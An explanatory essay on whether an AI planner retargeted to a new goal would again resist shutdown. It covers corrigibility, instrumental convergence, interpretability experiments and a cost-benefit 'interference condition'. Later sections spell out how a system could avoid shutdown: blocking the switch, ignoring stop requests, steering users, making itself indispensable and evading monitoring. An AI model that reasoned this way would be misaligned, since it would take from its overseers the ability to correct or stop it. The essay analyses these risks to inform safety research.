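# Whether a Retargeted AI Planner Learns to Avoid Shutdown Again

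## Reusable planners, retargeting and the claim about shutdown

Retargeting the search is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, until its outputs score well. Any goals the network has are by-products of that training and may differ from the ones the developers had in mind. The proposal depends on a guess that such networks come to contain a planner that accepts almost any goal. If the guess is right, developers could find the planner, replace its goal and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

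The main objection to the proposal is that the system may resist being shut down. A system that plans well for almost any goal should be able to work out that it will achieve less if people switch it off or change its goal, so its plans may include steps to stop them. Overwriting the goal would not obviously help, because the system could reason the same way about the new one.

### A goal goes in, a plan comes out

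The planner discussed here is what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls general-purpose search. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he describes it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It is also called goal-agnostic search. The search's target is the goal it is working towards at a given moment.

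The definition specifies the inputs and outputs but not the method. Many of Wentworth's readers had taken "search" to mean generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which would be far too slow for any large problem. People seldom plan that way. For example, someone with a full diary who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be, without comparing complete plans for the trip.

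Route-finding software is another example. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program finds routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as San Francisco or Sacramento, and builds on those instead of measuring every possible route. Each of these smaller problems is also a route-finding problem, so the procedure can run itself again, or "call itself," with different end points. The outermost call is the run that received the original request, Los Angeles to Seattle, and it sets the subproblems for the runs beneath it.

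A search that has to be quick needs rules of thumb. Wentworth argues that good ones depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide to which passage to try first. A program can derive this guide for any start and end points by ignoring the walls and solving the easier problem that remains. Limits on money, time and speed of travel likewise shape nearly every plan a person makes, whatever its goal. A search can also store solutions to recurring subproblems. If this is right, most of what makes a planner efficient would still be useful after its goal changed.

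Planning is only one part of solving problems, separate from gathering information, updating beliefs and carrying out the plan. A general-purpose search also need not solve every problem that someone could write down. Wentworth's model for general-purpose search is a human being. He gives the example of a man he calls Benito, who within a couple of years had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books internationally by Christmas. Most of these jobs came up only once, but Wentworth, who was one of the people Benito did them for, judged that he did them decently. Whether trained networks contain anything similar is disputed. Wentworth expects they do because training favours compact solutions, and one reusable planner takes up less space than many specialised ones.

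### The proposal to retarget the search

Five days before that essay, Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, had set out what one might do with such a planner. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and many alignment schemes of the time assumed good interpretability tools as one ingredient among several. Wentworth argued that with really good tools most of the other ingredients would be unnecessary. The argument needs two assumptions:

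- **Natural abstractions.** The system ends up with an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction, defined below). The hypothesis behind this is that the world's own structure favours certain high-level concepts, so that a network will tend to form ones that people can recognise.
- **Retargetable search.** The system ends up with a general-purpose internal search process of the sort just described.

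Given both, the procedure has three steps:

1. Identify the internal concept that corresponds to the chosen aim.
2. Identify the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that the concept becomes its target.

Retargeting in this sense replaces the target and leaves the search, along with its knowledge of the world, as it was.

The third step is ambiguous for a search that calls itself, since it may be working on many subproblems at once, each with its own target. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a version of this difficulty in the comments on Wentworth's proposal. Shah distinguished a system that is one big search from a system that uses search as a subroutine, with some other part deciding what to search for. Wentworth had roughly the second kind in mind, and Shah was unsure which part of it one would overwrite. Wentworth replied that only the outermost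 call should change. The search must still be able to create subproblems as it works toward the new target, because it plans by solving them. Shah accepted this as a plausible design for a trained program, but still expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training.

Wentworth also considered doing this to a human brain. Ordinary people plan only some of the time and otherwise run on habit, but he expected that a person whose search was hardwired to one target would pursue it and its subgoals single-mindedly. The concern about shutdown arises from those subgoals.

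Wentworth claims that the proposal eliminates the inner alignment problem, which is getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers picked. It leaves the outer alignment problem of picking a goal that would be good to pursue. He thinks some targets will be easier than others to express in the system's own concepts, and guesses that "user intention" is more likely to be expressible than "human values". Developers would probably have to repeat the retargeting during training, because the system might otherwise become misaligned before they retargeted it. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal, so he wanted a target that would leave people able to correct the mistake.

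### What it means to accept correction

The standard account of that property comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper written largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. An AI system is corrigible, on their definition, if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
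2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

The paper then studies shutdown on its own, as a small model of correction in general, and adds the condition that the agent must have no incentive to bring about its own shutdown. If the agent rated shutdown very highly, it might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes (2021) defines a corrigible AI more plainly as one that does not try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, and does not press the switch itself or persuade anyone else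 to. Correction resistance is acting to prevent one's own shutdown or a change of one's target, which the first half of that definition rules out.

Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to program a weak agent to stop at the press of a button. The problem they describe arises once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent without a button.

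### Subgoals that most goals share

The usual explanation for why an agent would consider any of those things goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, protect themselves from harm and, in almost all cases, protect their goals from modification, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies.

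In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a more careful thesis about reasons. An instrumental subgoal is one an agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argues that some instrumental subgoals are convergent, meaning that they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two of his examples are directly relevant to shutdown.

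The first is self-preservation. If an agent's goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make success more likely by still being around to act later. This gives it a reason to preserve itself now, even if it places no value on its own survival. The second is what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to advance its present goal in the future if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from altering the goal. Bostrom considers this the more basic of the two for software, because a program that can copy itself may have little use for any particular copy, but a copy with a different goal would not help advance the original one.

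Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might resist. People file tax returns for various reasons, mostly to stay out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to file them. On this account, resisting correction is more like filing a tax return than fearing death, so a network could resist correction even if a search for a survival instinct inside it found nothing.

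Knowing what its programmers wanted does not remove an agent's reason to resist being changed either. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises one utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) and then learns that its programmers had intended another. The agent still has an incentive to prevent a switch to the intended function, because the switch scores badly by its current one.

Bostrom lists exceptions to the thesis. An agent might willingly change its own final goals, for example, to make a promise credible to others who can inspect its goals, or because one of its goals concerns what its goals should be. Later work has begun to calculate how far the thesis holds across all possible goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, applies decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires and finds a bias towards preserving those desires, which agrees with Bostrom on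 this point.

### Two meanings of "anti-natural"

Alignment researchers often describe corrigibility as anti-natural, and they mean two different things by it.

In one use of the term, a property is anti-natural if it conflicts with the convergent subgoals. Training that rewards competence tends to reward habits of thought that are useful for nearly everything, such as keeping track of scarce resources and removing obstacles. Accepting shutdown conflicts with those habits. An anti-natural property isn't necessarily impossible or artificial, but pressure towards competence also works against it.

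In the other use, a property is anti-natural if no straightforward ranking of end states captures it. An end state is how the world stands once the plan is over. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is supposed to ensure "the humans will remain in control". A preference for futures where humans end up in control doesn't capture this, because it ignores what happens along the way. A plan could satisfy that preference by taking control away from people now and handing it back much later.

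A goal can be anti-natural in one sense without being anti-natural in the other. Suppose a courier is told to deliver a parcel without using motorways. No ranking of end states captures this instruction, since the parcel arrives either way, but avoiding motorways hardly threatens the courier's survival. Conversely, a goal of being switched off at midnight is easy to write as a preference about end states, but it conflicts with self-preservation after midnight. An argument that corrigibility is anti-natural in the second sense therefore does not, without further steps, show that it is anti-natural in the first, which is the sense that threatens retargeting.

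### The inheritance claim

Put together, the definition of search and the thesis about shared subgoals give an argument that a retargeted system will inherit the old system's resistance to correction:

1. The search is reusable. It accepts a new target and plans for it about as well as it did for the old one.
2. The system's knowledge of the world covers the system itself, including the fact that shutdown stops its plans and the fact that a change of target redirects them.
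3. The search exploits whatever helps its target, whether or not its developers foresaw it.
4. A new target therefore brings correction resistance back, even if the developers removed the old target completely and wrote nothing about survival into the new one.

The last line is an example of regeneration, in which the search derives a subgoal again after someone has removed it or replaced the target.

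A defender of retargeting cannot easily give up the first premise, because a search that isn't reusable can't be retargeted. The idea behind the premise is also widely shared. Bostrom holds that intelligent search for plans can serve any goal, and MIRI says roughly that it can, in principle, serve any compact goal.

The second premise distinguishes a dangerous planner from route-finding software. Such software accepts any destination and will use any road that shortens the trip, but its map shows only roads, so it never plans a route that involves disabling an off switch or an operator. A system that plans in the real world, and has learned about computers and the people who run them, has a model of the world that includes off switches and operators. Retargeting by definition leaves that knowledge in place.

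The third premise has a small precedent in a 2002 experiment, which Soares and colleagues cite. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby personal computers. Nobody had suggested a radio, but the design scored well and nothing in the algorithm ruled it out. The algorithm had no model of the world and no representation of shutdown, so the case supports only the third premise.

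The conclusion concerns only which actions the search would rate as worthwhile, and the strength of the incentive to avoid shutdown depends on how much shutdown would set back the target and how much would have to be given up to prevent it. The thesis about shared subgoals is also a claim about most targets, since it refers to "almost any" goal or "a wide range" of goals. Developers choose the new target, and they could choose one for which staying switched on is of no use, or one that consists entirely of deference to people. Bostrom's own argument applied only to goals that extend some way into the future. So even if all three premises are true, the proposal could still work, provided somebody can say which targets, if any, are exempt.

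## Whether trained networks contain a planner that accepts different goals

Retargeting requires a network that contains a planner and a replaceable target, meaning a part of the network that specifies what the planning is for and that developers could overwrite while everything else kept working. Experiments on trained networks often find less. A network may hold a plan, meaning that its internal activity encodes actions it will take later and that editing this activity changes those actions. It may also hold a world model, meaning information about what would follow from each possible action. Neither implies that the network has a replaceable target.

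### Why training might favour a reusable planner

Wentworth expects a replaceable target because he thinks training favors compact methods, even if nobody rewards compactness. Many settings of a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, would score equally well in training. A method that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to take almost any value, so a larger share of all possible settings implement it, and training is more likely to find one of them.

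If the training tasks are varied, the network also has to be general, and a few widely useful parts achieve that more compactly than a special part for each task. Evan Hubinger and colleagues used much the same reasoning in 2019 to argue that training could produce a system that runs its own internal search. Wentworth adds that a search that calls itself on subproblems has to accept different targets, even if the network's overall goal never changes.

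The argument identifies a pressure in training but includes no estimate of its strength. Training also favours methods that get good answers from limited computation, and the main objections are based on this second pressure.

### Shortcuts that serve only one goal

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah gave two reasons to doubt that the systems people worry about will work by retargetable search. First, this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and little is known about that, so it should be considered unlikely at the outset. Second, a model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but then most of the work of finding a good plan has gone into proposing the candidates. If developers replaced only the standard used in the final comparison, the model would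 still propose candidates that suited the old target.

Shah asked why training wouldn't build in shortcuts that work for only one goal if the search serves only that goal during training. Wentworth answered that a search's rules of thumb depend mostly on the environment, so most of them would still work if the goal changed.

Another commenter illustrated the objection with Stockfish, a chess engine that combines a search through possible moves with a finely tuned estimate of which positions lead to a win. If someone retargeted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board, the search would still run, but the estimate of winning chances would be a poor guide to keeping pawns, and the stored tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good guidance for the new target would probably take a separate course of learning. The commenter expected a severe loss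 of performance, because a good shortcut multiplies the speed of a search.

Wentworth largely accepted that specialised systems will beat general ones at their own tasks, but replied that specialised systems don't carry most of the risk of catastrophe. The commenter also pointed out that even people, who are generalists, are much better at some things than others, so a retargeted AI might pursue human values far less skilfully than it pursued whatever its training rewarded.

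This objection weakens both the proposal and the fear about shutdown. An engine that plans badly when its target is pawns would also plan badly when protecting its pawns from an operator. It might still avoid shutdown because of a habit left over from training, but not because of the new target.

### What skill at many goals implies

A mathematical result partly supports the idea of a reusable core. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The agent in the proof is a policy, a rule that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in order.

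The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which every state can eventually lead to every other. It also assumes a level of competence: for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is thus a maximum failure rate relative to a perfect agent. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who can query the policy, without looking inside the agent, can compute an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

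|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true probability if the agent can handle goals 51 steps deep, and within about 0.05 at a depth of 201. The estimate comes from giving the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Because the agent is competent, its first move shows which way is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the transition's probability.

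Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A second theorem shows that a model can't be extracted this way from agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can be perfect at its goals without revealing any of the probabilities through its choices.

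The result supports a reusable world model, but it does not show that the agent has a separate component for its goal. The policy takes a goal as input by definition, and the proof holds however the policy turns its inputs into actions. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without containing a planner. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

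The theorem also implies little about whether the agent would know about shutdown. An agent can meet the standard of competence and still be badly wrong about rare events, and shutdown may be rare. Permanent shutdown violates the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because the agent could never leave the shutdown state.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a small network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which learned the game by reinforcement learning, or training that adjusts a network to earn more reward. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but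 the version studied runs three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and another predicted whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the activity carried information about future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

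The team then tracked how these predictions changed from tick to tick. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and when a route proved unworkable, another replaced it. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan came to match the later moves more closely.

To test whether the network used these plans, the team built 200 levels in which the player had a short and a long route, and 200 in which one of the boxes did. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers edited its activity so that it marked squares on the short route as "never" and a square on the long route as the next step. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of the player levels, depending on which layer they edited, and in 56–81% of the box levels. With edits based on random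 probes, it did so in about 30% of the player levels and 4–32% of the box levels.

In similar work at the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a DRC network on difficult standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the activity the probe read changed the network's action as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% when they counted a success in any workable direction. Another probe read which marked square the network would fill next, the closest thing to a target in these tests. Editing that representation had the intended effect only 5% of the time, or 13% at best. When the researchers stopped forcing an inferior plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it, so editing a plan had left whatever produces the plans intact.

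A second paper from the same group, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains how much of this works at the level of individual weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each the size of the board. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high value on a square marks a future move from that square. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step caused a 58% drop in the share of levels solved, against about 10% for the other 37. The network builds a plan in them as follows:

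1. Weights that detect boxes, marked squares and the player write the first few moves of a route next to each.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy a move onto the neighbouring square, straight ahead or around a corner, so that the route lengthens with each tick.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the route until it disappears and an alternative can take over.
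4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other and the one with the stronger activity survives.

The kernels encode how each move changes a position, so they amount to part of a world model. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. In a 2024 paper, the group had leaned against this conclusion, reporting with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Their later account of competing routes makes that earlier claim harder to maintain, although the competition is local and somewhat biased rather than a comparison of complete plans.

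None of the Sokoban work shows a planner whose goal can be replaced. The planner works with marked squares anywhere on the board, but the goal of getting boxes onto them is built into the weights that start routes at those squares. The network has no input for specifying a different goal, such as lining the boxes up against a wall.

### Attempts to replace a target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to redirect a trained network in a simpler game, where the network moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels that track the cheese and edited them to make the network head for squares they chose. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average and editing all 11 scored 0.695, where a higher score means the network is more likely to follow the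 path to the chosen square. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The target is partly replaceable, but only in the sense that the destination can change, because each edit in effect changes where the network represents the cheese as being.

The closest test of Wentworth's proposal is in the essay *Searching for Goals*, which set out to retarget a small agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and had about five million parameters. Players have to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, so the game seemed likely to reward a planner that could switch between goals.

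The first attempt used linear probes to look for a goal in the agent's internal activations. These probes could predict which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing, but probes given only the contents of the game screen did equally well, because the surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Adding the first probes' patterns to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

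The second attempt changed the agent's weights. The experimenters trained copies of the agent further on altered rewards, for example rewarding only the killing of cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. However, each goal needed its own retraining, and the transplanted weights seemed to strengthen particular learned responses, such as attacking a nearby cow. The essay found no common set of weights that could be adjusted to give the agent an arbitrary goal, and it concludes that the agent has, at least in part, retargetable reflexes, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. A five-million-parameter agent trained on one game is weak evidence about much larger systems, and the essay suggests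 that agents built on language models may already have learned about any goal that developers would want to give them.

### Plans and goals inside language models

Language models are trained on about the most varied tasks of any AI system, so Wentworth's argument should apply to them if it applies anywhere. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning that a model does without writing it out. They counted something as a plan only if the model's internal representation of a later word both caused the model to produce that word and shaped the words leading up to it.

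In one of their tests, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" correctly, the model must already be planning to write "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and where models had failed, amplifying such features often corrected the error. On rhyming couplets, the larger models could pick a rhyme in advance, but they did not adapt the rest of the line to lead up to it.

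Larger models planned better, but they used different mechanisms for the two tasks. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as a set of piecemeal abilities, with the common and important kinds learned first, rather than one unified mechanism. For models of this size, that counts against the compactness argument. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training where a model's own bad plans have consequences, as in reinforcement learning, may create more pressure to plan.

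Models do not always use the representations that researchers can read from them. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The effect was close to zero in every other model, because those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

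*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on navigating to a goal square on a grid. Probes of the model's internal activity could locate the goal to within two squares on average. Once the model had finished reasoning, they could also identify its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they recovered the next five moves only 7% of the time. The researchers then tried to redirect the model by inserting activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers edited every layer, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the move. These results suggest that the model has a coarse map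 of the grid and a short plan, but they leave open whether any one part of the network stores the goal.

No single target explained the model's behaviour in these grids either. Whenever it needed a key to open a door, it fetched one, and it reached the goal every time. But in grids with no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Overwriting one goal would leave such associations in place.

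Other attempts to edit a model's internal state have had mixed results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of a model's internal activity predicted well how settled the model was on its next action, but steering that activity towards a chosen action worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random steering. The paper notes that edits elsewhere in the network might succeed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a success under more controlled conditions. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models to keep a written record of a changing state, then altered the internal representation of one entry without changing the text. The models applied the next operation to the altered value. However, the edited entry was a fact about the current state, not a goal.

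All of these models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, which also do a good deal of their planning in written reasoning that these experiments did not examine. Language models accept different goals in the sense that a user can supply a new one in the prompt, but nobody in this work has found a single internal place where a developer could write the goal instead. If no such place exists, that would be a bigger problem for Wentworth's proposal than for the argument about shutdown. The proposal requires developers to find and overwrite the goal inside the network, while the argument about shutdown requires only a system that plans well for whatever goal it receives, however it receives it.

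## How a planner gets from a new target to avoiding shutdown

Suppose developers retarget a capable planner to catalogue a library's 10,000 old maps. The library's staff can switch the system off, and the system knows this, just as it knows that the scanner overheats. The search might then proceed as follows:

1. The new target enters the outermost call, and the search drafts a plan: scan each map, read the place names, write a catalogue entry.
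2. The search looks for events that would leave maps uncatalogued.
3. The system's knowledge of the world supplies several. The scanner may break, the disk may fill up, and the staff may press the off switch.
4. Each of these becomes a subproblem, and the search calls itself to find a remedy, such as a spare part, more storage, or some way to keep the staff from pressing the switch.
5. The search adds a remedy to the plan if it raises the expected number of catalogued maps by more than it costs.

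The second step is part of planning well, because a good planner considers what might go wrong. In the maps, an operator at the off switch is one more thing that could stop the work. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The wiki entry *Avert instrumental pressure* makes the same point about paperclips, diamonds and human flourishing.

None of these steps requires a wish to survive. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) separates two reasons an AI system might have for staying on. It might stay on as a means to its goal, which is the usual worry, or training might lead it to treat staying on as an end in itself. These reasons would lead to different behavior if the library bought a second system that could catalogue the maps equally well. A system that valued staying on for its own sake would still resist shutdown, but the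 search described above would find no advantage in resisting, since the maps would be catalogued either way.

### When blocking the switch pays

Preventing shutdown takes time and resources that could have gone into the task, so it isn't always worthwhile. Whether it is depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the staff shut the system down if it leaves the switch alone.
- V is the value of finishing the task.
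- S is the value that the target gives to shutdown, including anything that happens afterwards.
- c is the cost of blocking the switch.

V, S and c are all on the target's own scale, which for the library is thousands of catalogued maps. To keep the sums simple, assume that a shutdown would come before the work begins and that blocking always succeeds. The two options are then worth:

Leaving the switch alone: (1 − p)V + pS

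Blocking the switch: V − c

Blocking is worth more when V − c > (1 − p)V + pS, which simplifies to

p(V − S) > c

This is the interference condition. The left side is the expected loss from shutdown, and the planner does better by blocking shutdown when that loss is greater than what it loses by blocking. Suppose there is a 20% chance of shutdown (p = 0.2) and blocking the switch takes the time needed to catalogue a thousand maps (c = 1). The table shows the result for four targets.

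| V | S | Leaving the switch alone | Blocking it | p(V − S) | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 2 | Block |
| 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 5 | 1.2 | Block |
| 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.8 | Leave it alone |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Press the switch |

The first three rows differ only in the size of the collection. With 4,000 maps instead of 6,000, the search would leave the switch alone. A system could therefore accept shutdown during small jobs and resist it during a large one without any change in its reasoning.

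In the last row, the target is to be off. Shutdown meets this target better than anything else the system could do, so the best plan is to bring it about. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building systems with this target because a system with access to its own off-button "will simply push it and be done". A system without access might do harm to make someone else press the button, a danger that Soares and colleagues warned of.

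The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result in 2024, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it. An agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. In the notation used here, which one it does depends on the sign of V − S. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Because of the second assumption, the theorem doesn't cover a target that penalizes tampering itself.

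### Small risks that add up

A system that runs for a long time faces the risk of shutdown repeatedly, so a 20% chance may not be as high as it seems. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns the same reward at every step until people shut it down. The agent can give up some reward once to remove the risk for good, which always works in the model.

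In Saklakov's example, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. If the agent never interferes, its future is worth about 50 steps of reward. If it interferes at once, its future is worth 99 steps of reward minus the penalty for interfering. Even a 1% chance of shutdown per step therefore makes interfering worthwhile if the penalty is below about 49 steps of reward.

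The result depends heavily on how much the agent values future reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same formulas give about 9.2 steps of reward for leaving people in control and 9 for interfering, even with no penalty for interfering. Interfering yields less because the agent gets no reward during the step it spends on it.

### Attempts that fail or backfire

Real attempts to avoid shutdown might not work. The first theorem in *Corrigibility* covers an action that only lowers the chance of a press. If the action reduces that chance from p to p′, and the agent bears its cost only if it keeps running, the proof by Soares and colleagues implies that the action pays when

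(p − p′)(V − S) > (1 − p′)c

If p′ is zero, this is the same as the interference condition. If the library system can only halve the risk, from 20% to 10%, the action is still worthwhile with 10,000 maps at stake, since 1 is greater than 0.9. With 6,000 maps it isn't, although a method certain to work would be.

A failed attempt may also alarm the staff into ordering a shutdown they would not otherwise have ordered. Clark (2026) includes this risk in a fuller calculation in *The Veto Variable*, along with the chance that a failed attempt goes unnoticed. If every failure in the 10,000-map example leads to immediate shutdown, an attempt that succeeds 95% of the time is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, which is more than the 8 from leaving the switch alone. An attempt that succeeds 80% of the time is worth only 7. The attempt has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth making. Reliable monitoring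 can therefore make interference a bad plan without changing the system's target, although a system confident of escaping notice might still interfere.

If no available action passes this test, Clark calls the expected loss from shutdown "a regret, not a plan". The target would still be better met without the switch, but the search has no way to get rid of it without unacceptable drawbacks. Good behaviour under these conditions is weak evidence about what the system would do if an easier or safer method became available.

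### The cheapest way to stay on

Since the search compares methods, c is the lowest cost of any method that works. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. An AI chooses an action that a human may want to stop. It can unplug its off switch at a cost, and it can also decide whether to obey a request to stop. Stopping is worth nothing to its goal, so S = 0. Suppose the human is certain to object, so p = 1. Unplugging the switch satisfies the interference condition because it costs less than the action is worth, but ignoring the request is better because it has no cost. If the designers make it impossible to ignore the request, unplugging the switch becomes the best choice.

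Some ways of avoiding shutdown leave the off switch untouched. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or respond to such a request by opening a new chat window. Carey and Everitt also point out that a system can obey every request and keep its user well informed, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since an informed user may never ask to switch it off if doing so would cause serious harm.

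Clark expects methods of this kind to be more attractive than open resistance, and compares AI systems with employees, firms and government contractors, which all depend on someone who can dismiss them. They often respond by making themselves hard to replace, lobbying, and controlling what that person knows, but almost never by overthrowing that person. Open resistance takes a lot of resources and is likely to provoke the outcome it is meant to prevent. The comparison suggests that the planner's way of avoiding shutdown might look much like ordinary helpfulness or persuasion, which would make it difficult to detect from behaviour alone.

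### When an interruption helps

The calculation so far leaves out any link between shutdown and how well the task is going. Operators usually have reasons for pressing the switch, and sometimes the reason is a mistake that the system would also be better off avoiding. V should therefore be the value of continuing in the cases where operators would press the switch.

Suppose the library's staff would intervene only if the system had started attaching entries to the wrong maps, and suppose continuing would spoil 2,000 entries another cataloguer had already made. Stopping would then score 2 higher than continuing under the target. V − S is −2, so the search favors keeping the switch working over blocking it. Clark notes that this can hold even for an agent that is certain of its goal, because people may catch errors in how it pursues that goal. The benefit of keeping the switch working shrinks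 as the system makes fewer mistakes, or estimates that it does.

The choice of target also affects p. If the developers picked a target that suits them, they will seldom want to press the switch, so blocking it adds little to a plan's score. If they picked badly, they would probably want to stop the plans that score best. A capable system could predict this, so p would be highest for the targets that most need correcting.

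### When people want to change the goal

The same condition covers a change of target. V is still the value of finishing the current task, but S becomes the value, judged by the current target, of what the system would achieve with the new one. Hudson treats shutdown as a special case of a goal change, where the new goal is to shut down at once. Conversely, changing an agent's goal is like shutting it down and starting a different agent in its place.

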